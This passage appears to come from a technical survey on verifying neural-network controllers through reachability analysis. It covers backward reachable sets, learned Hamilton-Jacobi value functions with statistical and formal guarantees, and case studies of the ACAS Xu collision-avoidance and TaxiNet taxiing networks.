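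This calculation needs only an enclosure of the dynamics, even though its result is an under-approximation. The enclosure includes every real trajectory and some that cannot occur, so the nearest miss it allows is at least as close as the nearest real one. Using the enclosure can therefore only make the ball too small.

Sidrane and Tumova tested the method over seven steps on a robot with two state variables and a policy with three layers of ten neurons:

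| Balls per step | Total time | Share of the true set covered, all steps | Share covered at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 59% | 34% |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 88% | 64% |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 94% | 80% |

With 15 or 25 balls per step, but not with five, the union was large enough to prove that every state in one proposed starting area reaches the goal. The proof lets different starting states reach the goal at different steps, which FaBRIC's single inner box does not allow. However, the seventh step took more than half of the solving time, and Sidrane and Tumova name scalability as the method's main limitation.

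Akinwande and colleagues compared BURNS with three searches of their own, running each five steps back from the goal. They reimplemented BURNS from its published description, so some of the differences may come from their code or settings. On TORA with the small policy, BURNS found a set 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but took 33 seconds, while CRISP took 8.5.

BURNS found no set of nonzero volume for any of the unicycle or attitude policies. In six dimensions, even 50 million samples from the operating region contained too few states that reach the goal. The other methods sample only from the much smaller outer box. CRISP gave the largest set on every unicycle and attitude policy except one, where CLEAN did better.

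The certified sets were still small. For attitude control, the goal set has a volume of 1, but the set CRISP certified five steps before the goal had a volume of about 0.0007, smaller than the set of initial states. CRISP took about an hour and a half to find this set, while SHARP took five hours to find one a fifth the size.

### What a few backward steps save

For the complete strategy, Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with a forward method they had developed earlier, which also solves mixed-integer programs. FaBRIC used only two to five backward steps. With the medium policies, the times were:

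| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

Across all three policy sizes, the avoidance check was 4 to 7 times faster on the unicycle and about 1.7 times faster on attitude control, but about 3 times slower on TORA. The goal check sped up by about as much on the unicycle but was slower on the other two systems.

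These figures count each property separately, although a single forward run checks both. For both properties together, FaBRIC was still 2 to 4 times faster than the forward method on the unicycle, but it took about twice as long on attitude control. FaBRIC's two runs begin with the same forward steps, so an implementation that shared those steps would be somewhat faster.

The unicycle result is surprising because only three of the 50 steps ran backward. With the small policy, 50 forward steps took 1,303 seconds, while 47 forward and three backward steps took 292. If the first 47 steps took the same time in both runs, the last three forward steps must have taken about 1,000 seconds. FaBRIC divided its forward steps into four symbolic runs of ten steps and one of seven. Much of the saving may therefore come from avoiding a long, slow final run, and dividing the forward steps differently might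 also avoid it. Akinwande and colleagues did not test other divisions, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of working backward.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

The three test systems come from ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth round for neural-network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same computer:

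- CORA encloses states in polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds on the policy with Taylor models, which enclose the motion of the system in a polynomial plus an error interval.
- JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

All four tools computed reachable sets forward. JuliaReach's library can also propagate sets backward through a network, using the method of Forets and Schilling, but the algorithm it used in the competition starts from the initial states.

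The benchmarks have up to 12 state variables, and most run in continuous time, so a proof also covers the moments between control steps. Some results for the three tools that attempted the most benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
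| Attitude | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller initial set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller initial set only | Not verified | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not verified | No result | Smaller initial set only |

The quadrotor was the only 12-variable system that any tool verified. The other, an airplane, violated its specification, and the tools found a counterexample within seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts so often, so error has more chances to build up. No network had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

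Tools in this competition routinely split the initial set, the remedy that Rober and colleagues doubted for their robot. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and the navigation robot's into 640. For a second navigation policy, trained to be robust to input errors, 25 pieces were enough. CORA took 2 seconds on that policy, compared with 412 seconds on the first.

The model of the controller also affects the verification result. A digital controller holds each action until the next control step, but immrax models the network as reacting continuously. Under this model, a pendulum controller that the other three tools had verified violated its specification.

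FaBRIC's unicycle test used the same initial set and number of steps as the competition, with a policy of similar size. The competition tools took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that their car reaches a smaller goal than FaBRIC's, while FaBRIC took 261 seconds and its forward baseline took 1,158. The comparison is rough because the policies, goals and computers differed, but it suggests that FaBRIC improved on a slow forward method without matching the fastest ones.

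Results on attitude control are harder to compare because FaBRIC covered 10 steps instead of 30 and used an initial set with a billion times the volume. The mixed-integer method may be worth its extra computation time on sets that large, where faster tools tend to lose precision. Nobody has yet run the competition tools on FaBRIC's version of the problem.

These benchmarks also favour forward analysis because of the sets each method starts from. The unicycle's initial set is a box with a volume of 0.00000025. Its unsafe set in the FaBRIC test covers every heading and a wide range of speeds, because hitting the obstacle counts as a failure whatever the car's direction. The unsafe set has about 16 million times the volume of the initial set, so backward analysis has to bound the policy over a much larger region from the first step. A problem with many possible starting states and a small, fully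 specified unsafe set would favour backward analysis instead.

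## Learned value functions with statistical or formal guarantees

A grid is too large to store when the system has more than about five state variables. A neural network can represent the same value function V with far fewer numbers, but the size of its errors and the side of the true boundary they fall on are not known in advance. Some researchers simulate the system from random states and bound how often the network is wrong. Others try to prove that an inequality holds at every state.

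### Training a network on the equation itself

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network V_θ that takes a state x and a time t and returns an estimate of V(x,t). Nobody has to supply correct values of V, because the training signal comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. At randomly drawn states and times, the loss measures how far the network is from satisfying it:

|min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H, l − V_θ }|

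At the final time T, the loss also includes a multiple of |V_θ − l|. Without this term, any constant below the minimum of l would have zero loss. Training starts at time T, where the correct value function is l, and gradually includes earlier times.

The network uses sine activations. A ReLU network has a constant gradient on each of its linear pieces, so it is poorly suited to a loss that depends on gradients. On a two-vehicle collision problem, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks had errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

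The memory DeepReach needs depends on the number of weights in its network. With three hidden layers of 512 neurons, a network for three state variables has about 530,000 weights, and each further variable adds 512. A grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ values for ten variables. More complicated value functions may need larger networks or longer training, and Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the growth in computational requirements with dimension in general.

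The analysis covered the best control against the worst disturbance. Training took 16 hours for the two-vehicle problem in three variables, and the volume error was 0.43 per cent compared with a grid solution. Training on the same problem in six variables took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy. A nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. Its solution included states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to hit each other, which an analysis of each pair of vehicles separately would miss. A ten-variable problem with two cars passing a stranded vehicle took 25 hours.

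### Why a low training error proves nothing

The training loss is evaluated only at sampled points. In the nine-variable problem, 100,000 training rounds with 65,000 points each give 6.5 billion points. If these were spread evenly over the nine state variables and time, there would be fewer than ten points along each axis.

A function can be far from the correct solution even when its average error in the equation is tiny. In the earlier example of |V′| = 1, the zigzag that touches zero at the midpoint, where the correct value is ½, satisfies the equation everywhere except at three kinks. Suppose a smooth function follows this zigzag but rounds off each kink over a width of one millionth. A batch of 65,000 random points would miss all three kinks about four times out of five, giving a measured loss of zero.

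Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult.

### Building in the boundary condition

Singh and colleagues removed one source of error with a variant called ExactBC. Their value function has the form

V_θ(x,t) = l(x) + (T − t)·O_θ(x,t),

where O_θ is the network. At t = T the second term vanishes, so V_θ equals l whatever the network's weights are. Training then has only one loss to minimize, and nobody has to choose how much weight the boundary condition gets.

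They compared the two versions by the share of the state space that a statistical test could certify at a safety level of 99.99 per cent:

| System | State variables | DeepReach | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel, a simple walking model | 2 | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% | 68.6% |

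For the bicycle robot, average accuracy was a poor guide to how much volume could be certified. Before certification, DeepReach recovered 92 per cent of the volume of a coarse grid solution and ExactBC recovered 95 per cent. Yet the test certified about 50 per cent more volume for ExactBC than for DeepReach, because the largest errors determine how far the boundary has to move.

Later work tries to make training more reliable. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists methods that guide the network with solutions of simpler linear problems, or with model predictive control, which searches for good action sequences in simulation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) addresses DeepReach's need for large amounts of data to locate the boundary in complex systems. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional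 Systems* (2026) reports that standard training fails on a spacecraft-docking problem, where the loss gives almost no signal over most of the state space and errors at short horizons compound into longer ones.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works in discrete time and does not use the gradient of V. It trains over successive time windows and reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions and on a racing task with image-like inputs. These results only measure accuracy, so certifying such a network still requires a separate argument.

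### Raising the threshold until simulations stop failing

A learned value function also defines a controller, which at each state picks the action that raises V_θ fastest. If V_θ labels a state safe but this controller enters the unsafe set from there, the label is unreliable. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses such failures to correct the network. Let δ be the highest V_θ(x,0) among all states from which the controller enters the unsafe set. Every state with a value above δ is then safe under this controller, since a failure there would have made δ larger.

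Finding δ exactly is too hard, so they estimate it:

1. Draw N random states with V_θ(x,0) > δ. In the first round, draw from the whole state space.
2. Simulate the controller from each of them.
3. If any run enters the unsafe set, raise δ to the highest value among the failed starts and return to item 1.
4. Stop when all N runs are safe.

The last round gives a guarantee by a short argument. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the remaining states fail. A single random draw then avoids the failures with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all avoid them with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To limit the risk of being misled by a lucky sample to β, the analyst chooses N so that

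(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/β)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, this requires about 20,700 simulations. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁸ only doubles the number. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁹ while keeping β at 10⁻⁹ requires about 21 billion, which would take eight months at 1,000 simulations per second, or six hours at a million per second.

This calculation covers one round with a region fixed before sampling. An analyst who may test up to ten thresholds should assign each a tenth of β, which increases N by about 11 per cent in the first example.

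Lin and Bansal used a more cautious formula from scenario optimization, a method that chooses a solution using randomly sampled constraints and bounds how many of the unseen ones it violates:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, it gives 75,683 simulations, about twice as many as the direct calculation. The test used a car with three state variables and a network whose training was deliberately cut short. The procedure stopped after four rounds with δ = 0.373, so it certified only starting states with a predicted clearance above 0.373 m, which is larger than the obstacle's 0.25 m radius.

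### Accepting a few failures

A single bad region can push δ so high that little of the state space remains. Lin and Bansal later allowed some simulations to fail, in exchange for a weaker bound. If k of N runs fail, the bound ε has to satisfy

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true rate is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ.

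For three vehicles with nine state variables, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, a rate of 0.0198 per cent. The true rate is below about 0.021 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. In another comparison on the same system, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the certified share of the state space from 56 to 81 per cent.

Lin and Bansal derived the same bound from conformal prediction, a technique that uses a separate set of samples to calibrate statements about new ones. They scored each starting state by how close its simulated run came to the unsafe set. Given k failures among N samples, the safe fraction follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For k = 0, the probability that this fraction is below 1 − ε is again (1 − ε)ᴺ. They also proved that split conformal prediction, the version they used, reduces to scenario optimization in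 general.

Neither version can compensate for a poor network. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no states could be certified at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. Retraining the network on simulation outcomes, with much heavier penalties for errors that were too optimistic, raised the certified share of the state space from zero to 19 per cent. Without no-go zones, the gain was smaller, from 33.4 to 36.6 per cent.

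### A rate is not a guarantee for each state

The bound limits the fraction of failing states under the distribution the analyst sampled from. The failing states may lie close together, and a vehicle may visit them often. If the sampled region is a box in nine variables, a smaller box with 0.1 per cent of its volume can be 46 per cent as wide along every axis, and one with a billionth of its volume can be a tenth as wide.

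The guarantee therefore no longer holds if the starting states come from a different distribution or an opponent chooses them. It also depends on the simulator, including any disturbances in it. Each simulated run uses only one disturbance sequence, so a run that stays safe might have failed under another. Lin and Bansal leave guarantees against worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Value functions that err on the safe side

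DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally, although only one direction is dangerous. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, instead train a network towards a subsolution of the equation. This is a function W that satisfies

∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0 and W ≤ l.

For a fixed policy without disturbances, H = ∇W·f, so the left side of the first inequality is the rate at which W changes along the trajectory. W therefore never falls. If the trajectory enters the unsafe set at time s, then l ≤ 0 there, and the second inequality gives W ≤ 0. Since W has not fallen, W ≤ 0 at the start too. Every unsafe start therefore has W ≤ 0, so the set where W ≤ 0 contains the true backward set.

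The argument also covers disturbances, because H is then computed with the disturbance that lowers W fastest. If the control can be chosen freely, the action that attains the maximum in H keeps W from falling, so a system that starts with W > 0 and applies this action continuously stays safe. If W has kinks, a theorem called the comparison principle replaces the argument about its rate of change.

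For example, with the robot on a line where ẋ = x − 1, lowering the exact value function by 0.02 for each remaining second produces a subsolution. With three seconds left, this moves the boundary from 0.950 to 0.953, which is on the safe side of the true boundary.

Givens and colleagues guarantee W ≤ l through the form of the function,

V_θ = l − (T − t)·softplus(network output),

because softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. This holds for any weights. Training has to establish the other inequality, and it aims for ∂V_θ/∂t + H ≥ ε, so that errors smaller than the margin ε do no harm. A second loss term keeps at least one of the two conditions close to equality. Without it, the network labelled every state unsafe. Using that network as a safety filter caused collisions in 34.8 per cent of runs, compared with 17.8 per cent without any filter, since a function that labels everything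 unsafe gives little guidance on how to steer.

The exact solution of the equation with the margin ε is provably a subsolution and lies at most ε(T − t) below the true value. The trained network only approximates that solution, so this proof does not cover it. The network's guarantee is conditional on ∂V_θ/∂t + H being at least −δ everywhere. In that case, V_θ can fall by at most δT along a trajectory, so the set where V_θ ≤ δT contains the true backward set.

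But they checked this inequality only at 200,000 random points. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the δ they obtained makes it hold for 99 per cent of states and times. The proof needs it to hold along the entire trajectory, and many trajectories could pass through a small region where it fails. The result therefore does not even show that the enlarged set contains 99 per cent of the unsafe states.

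The network's measured errors were mostly conservative. For two aircraft in six variables, ConDR labelled 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states safe, compared with 1.23 per cent for DeepReach with the exact boundary condition. But it labelled 0.65 per cent of the safe states unsafe, about twice DeepReach's rate. With three variables, it labelled no unsafe states safe in four of five training runs.

Givens and colleagues also used each network as a safety filter, which overrides a simple controller when V_θ ≤ 0. The collision rates were:

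| System and starting states | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, safe starts, simple pursuer | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, safe starts, learned pursuer | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, safe starts, simple pursuer | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, safe starts, learned pursuer | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, unchecked starts | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
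| Quadrotor, unchecked starts | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the first four rows, the best control could have avoided every collision, so any that occurred are failures of the filter. Some collisions in the last two rows may have been unavoidable. The filters intervened about equally often, except on the quadrotor, where ConDR's filter intervened in 1.4 per cent of steps and DeepReach's in 0.6 per cent.

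### Proving the error bound over the whole domain

A solver can close the gap that sampling leaves, at least for small systems. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, translate the network and its derivatives into formulas and ask a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for a counterexample. The solver looks for a state where the error at the final time exceeds ε₁, or for a state and time where the error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation exceeds ε₂. If it finds one, the network trains on more points nearby. If it proves that none exists, then

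|V_θ − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

throughout the domain. This supplies the error bound that most grid solvers lack. If ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 and the horizon is two seconds, the set where V_θ ≤ 0.05 contains the true backward set.

The bound is conservative because it applies the largest error at every moment of every trajectory. Solanki and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce both the average error and the largest error in each batch. Their worked example computes a forward set for a system with only two state variables, position and velocity. The software also includes backward problems and a pursuit game. Such solver queries are undecidable in general when they involve nonlinear functions, so the check may not finish.

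### Searching for counterexamples until none remain

A value function can certify a policy without solving the equation accurately. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu et al., 2024) requires only that every state the function labels safe satisfies the safety constraint and that the given policy never leaves this set of states. As with a barrier certificate, these conditions guarantee safety at all future steps. The proof involves only one step, so errors cannot accumulate over a horizon.

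The program Cersyve first trains a value network in the usual way. It then searches for counterexamples with a gradient method, 1,000 starting points at a time, and retrains on the ones it finds. Once the search finds hardly any more, a mixed-integer linear program checks the whole state space. This check either proves both properties or returns another counterexample, in which case training resumes.

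Three additions make this practical. The first makes nearby states more likely to activate the same ReLUs, which reduces the number of linear pieces. For a unicycle, this cut the final check from 2,598 seconds to 12. The second directs the counterexample search along the boundary of S, where most counterexamples lie. The third adds safe states that enter S in one step, which counteracts the tendency of S to shrink during retraining. For a cart-pole, this raised the certified share of the safe states from 1.4 to 40.4 per cent.

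Cersyve found a verified network for all nine of its test tasks:

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Final check | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 4 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 3 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
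| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 6 s | 40% |

Yang and colleagues estimated the percentages in the last column from 100-step simulations, so they are not part of the proof. The proofs apply to simplified models that have no disturbances and use small ReLU networks, fitted to data, in place of nonlinear dynamics or constraints. Yang and colleagues did not bound the fitting error. Eight of the nine policies are linear with limits on the action. Only the robot dog example tests a neural policy, and it uses a single fitted network to represent the dynamics and the policy together.

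Success is not certain on a new task either. Yang and colleagues list four possible failures: retraining may keep producing new counterexamples, the gradient search may miss counterexamples that the verifier finds, the verifier may run out of time, or S may shrink until it is empty. The robot arm needed 15 verification attempts, and without the third addition its certified set was empty.

### Adapting the methods to a given policy

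Most of these methods analyse a controller other than the learned policy that someone may want to certify:

| Method | Controller analysed | Change needed for a given policy π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach and ExactBC | Best control | Put π into the equation and retrain |
| Lin and Bansal | Controller derived from V_θ | Simulate π instead |
| ConDR | Best control | Put π into the equation and retrain |
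| Solanki and colleagues | Best control | Also describe π to the solver |
| Cersyve | A given policy | None if π is piecewise linear |

DeepReach requires the same change to the equation as a grid solver, and the policy can again remain a black box. Without disturbances, the analyst can skip the equation and train the network directly on simulated values, because one simulation from x gives the policy's value there up to numerical error.

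The statistical method is the easiest to adapt. Lin and Bansal point out that it works with any value function and any policy. An analyst who already has a set of initial states doesn't need a value function, because the same bound applies to simulations of π from random states in that set. A value function is useful when the analyst wants to know which other initial states are acceptable.

By the argument above, ConDR's derivation also applies directly to a fixed policy. Turning it into a proof would require a solver to check the inequality at every state and time, as Solanki and colleagues do. The solver's formulas would then include the whole policy network, which could make the check impractical for a large policy even if the system has few state variables.

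Cersyve has the same difficulty. Its value network has 64 ReLUs and appears twice in the second check, once for the current state and once for the next. A fitted dynamics network adds another 64 ReLUs, so the program has up to 192 binary variables. A policy with two layers of 256 ReLUs would add up to 512 more. Alternatively, the analyst can certify a small backup policy and build a safety filter that switches to it whenever the large policy's next action would take the system out of S. As with the earlier filters, the proof then covers only the large policy combined with the filter.

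## Case studies of aircraft collision avoidance and camera-guided taxiing

Aircraft collision avoidance suits backward analysis. An encounter can begin from any direction and at almost any speed, but it ends in a near collision only if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of the best manoeuvre for each situation. Researchers later compressed an early version of the table about a thousandfold by training 45 neural networks to imitate it. Reluplex analysed these networks in 2017. Once a second, one network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.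 The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

Most research on the ACAS Xu networks checks one output at a time. A typical property requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) verified three such properties on all the networks to which they apply. ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

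The networks can pass all these checks and still cause a collision. Each check covers a single advisory, but an encounter can last more than two minutes, and every turn changes the inputs used to choose the next advisory. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) therefore proposed the whole encounter as a benchmark.

### Searching backward from a near collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters under ideal conditions. In their model the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft carrying the system follows every advisory exactly and at once.

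They avoid inverting the networks by rounding the state before a network receives it, a step called quantization. Every state in the same grid cell then produces the same advisory, so running the network once settles the whole cell, whatever the network's size or architecture. With the turn rate c fixed for one second, the motion is linear in eight variables, the positions and velocities of both aircraft:

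x′ = exp(A_c)·x, so x = exp(−A_c)·x′.

A matrix exponential always has an inverse, so this backward step is exact. The search works as follows:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small polytopes, each paired with the advisory that led to it.
2. Move a polytope back by one second under that advisory.
3. Find the grid cells that the new polytope touches, and run the networks on each cell. There are five candidate networks, because the advisory before that is still unknown.
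4. Keep the parts of the polytope where a network gives the required advisory, and repeat from item 2.
5. Report a possible collision if a part reaches the edge of the system's range, 60,760 feet (18.5 km) from the intruder. If no parts remain, no encounter leads to that polytope.

If every search ends with an empty backward set and never reaches the edge, the quantized system is safe for encounters of any length.

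If a search reaches the edge, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the simulation ends in a collision, they have found a real counterexample; otherwise, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either certifies the quantized system or finds a collision in the original one.

### The collisions it found

With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 polytopes to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks collided in the same encounters. Bak and Tran describe four cases:

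- A fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way.
- An aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it. The networks turn it back into that path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides with an intruder that was 75 seconds from losing vertical separation when the encounter began.
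- An encounter with a slow intruder ends in a collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

In the last case, the switch happens just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Rober and colleagues' ground robot had a similar fault, caused by a jump between 0 and 2π.

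Random testing rarely finds such cases. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were converging in altitude, there was about one collision in 21 million encounters. In the collisions found among 150 million of these converging encounters, the aircraft equipped with the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the third case.

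Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But the proof holds only for the quantized system, so it would apply to an aircraft only if that aircraft used the same rounding step. It also checks for collisions only once a second. When two aircraft fly straight toward each other, both at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks.

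These results concern research networks, not the fielded system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the decision logic of the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, as a large numeric table. A collision caused by networks that imitate an early version of the table does not show that the current version is faulty.

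### Exact maps of the advisories

Julian and Kochenderfer had already analysed whole encounters in the forward direction for simpler networks inspired by ACAS X. Their method divides the state space into cells, finds every advisory that a network can give in each cell, and follows what happens under each one. It therefore treats a cell on the boundary between "weak left" and "strong left" as producing both, so the analysis includes encounters that cannot happen.

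In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret (2020) measured the share of cells that lie on a boundary. With 40 divisions along each of three variables, the share is at least 5.1 per cent. Increasing the divisions to 200 lowers it to 1.0 per cent but produces 125 times as many cells.

They propose computing the exact region where each advisory applies. The outputs for which "strong left" has the highest score form a polytope, and their method carries this polytope back through the network layer by layer. Each ReLU layer can split it into many pieces. A forward analysis can then intersect its reachable set with the five regions and apply the corresponding turn in each, so no state gets two advisories unless it lies exactly on a boundary.

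This method runs backward through the network but forward through time, so it computes the preimage of an advisory, not of a collision. Matoba and Fleuret tested only the backward pass through the network, mapping the advisories for one fixed angle of approach. Their network had 16 neurons and agreed with the table about 96 per cent of the time. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each.

Bak and Tran's backward search handled the larger networks. They compared it with a forward analysis that had taken 227 processor-hours on a simpler system with fixed speeds. At the same speeds, their search took 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most about two processor-hours. However, the forward method can also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran assume do not occur.

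### Failures of a camera-guided aircraft

The collision-avoidance networks receive the state as a short list of numbers. TaxiNet, a research system for steering an aircraft along a runway, has to estimate the state from pictures. A camera on the right wing supplies the images, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance p̂ from the centreline and its heading error θ̂. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

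φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and becomes unsafe if it is 10 m from the centreline.

As described earlier, Chakraborty and Bansal rendered a camera image at each of about a million grid points and used the resulting actions in a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. They also computed the backward set for an ideal network that always estimates the state correctly. States that are unsafe only with the real network point to failures of vision:

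- Near the edge of the runway, with the aircraft pointing outward, the camera sees little of the runway and the estimates are poor.
- The unsafe region is larger to the right of the centreline, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there.
- About 110 m along the runway, the network mistakes a side marking for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the runway.
- At night this marking is too dark to cause trouble. Further along, however, the centreline is too dark as well, and some starts that are safe in the morning become unsafe.

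Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed the cause of the third failure by covering the marking with a runway-coloured patch in the images. From the same start, the aircraft then stayed on the runway. Random simulations needed an average of 145 attempts to find this failure once.

The whole analysis took 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a full trajectory from every grid point was estimated to take more than two months. The grid method is faster because it needs only one image per state and reuses the result for every trajectory that passes nearby.

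The calculation is good at finding faults, but finding none would not certify the system, because the calculation samples the network only at the grid points. Each set also covers only one runway at one time of day. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) trained a network to represent the backward sets over different times of day and cloud conditions. It again identified brightly lit runway markings as a cause of failure.

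### Replacing the camera with a network

A proof needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to write such a description for real images.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network. This generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers, into an 8 × 16 greyscale image. The extra numbers represent differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. The generator and TaxiNet together form a single network with four inputs, small enough for a verifier to analyse.

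Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They marked the cells outside the runway as unsafe and worked backward, marking every cell from which the aircraft could move into a marked cell. All unmarked cells are safe for the generated images, and they include starts anywhere across the runway with a reasonably small heading error. They also used forward analysis to prove that an aircraft starting with a heading error of up to 10 degrees gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

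This proof is consistent with the failure at the side marking because the two studies cover different parts of the runway. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on images from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m along the runway, while Chakraborty and Bansal studied positions from 100 to 250 m. A generator trained without images of the marking would not be expected to reproduce it.

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how close it could come to each training image. One version had learned to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have covered few images with a dash in view. The version they used came much closer, but they had to exclude some extreme values of the two extra numbers, which produced distorted images. This test can reveal training images that the generator fails to reproduce, but not conditions absent from the training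 data.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) made the extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of those conditions. For taxiing, their smallest generator had 50,000 parameters and matched unseen images better than Katz and colleagues' 232,000-parameter generator.

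One case study involves a simulated car that must brake before reaching an obstacle, with its states divided into 10,000 cells. Verification using a generator from earlier work proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, whereas the previous best method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Combining backward analysis from the collision states with forward analysis supplied 3,774 of the safety proofs. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours.

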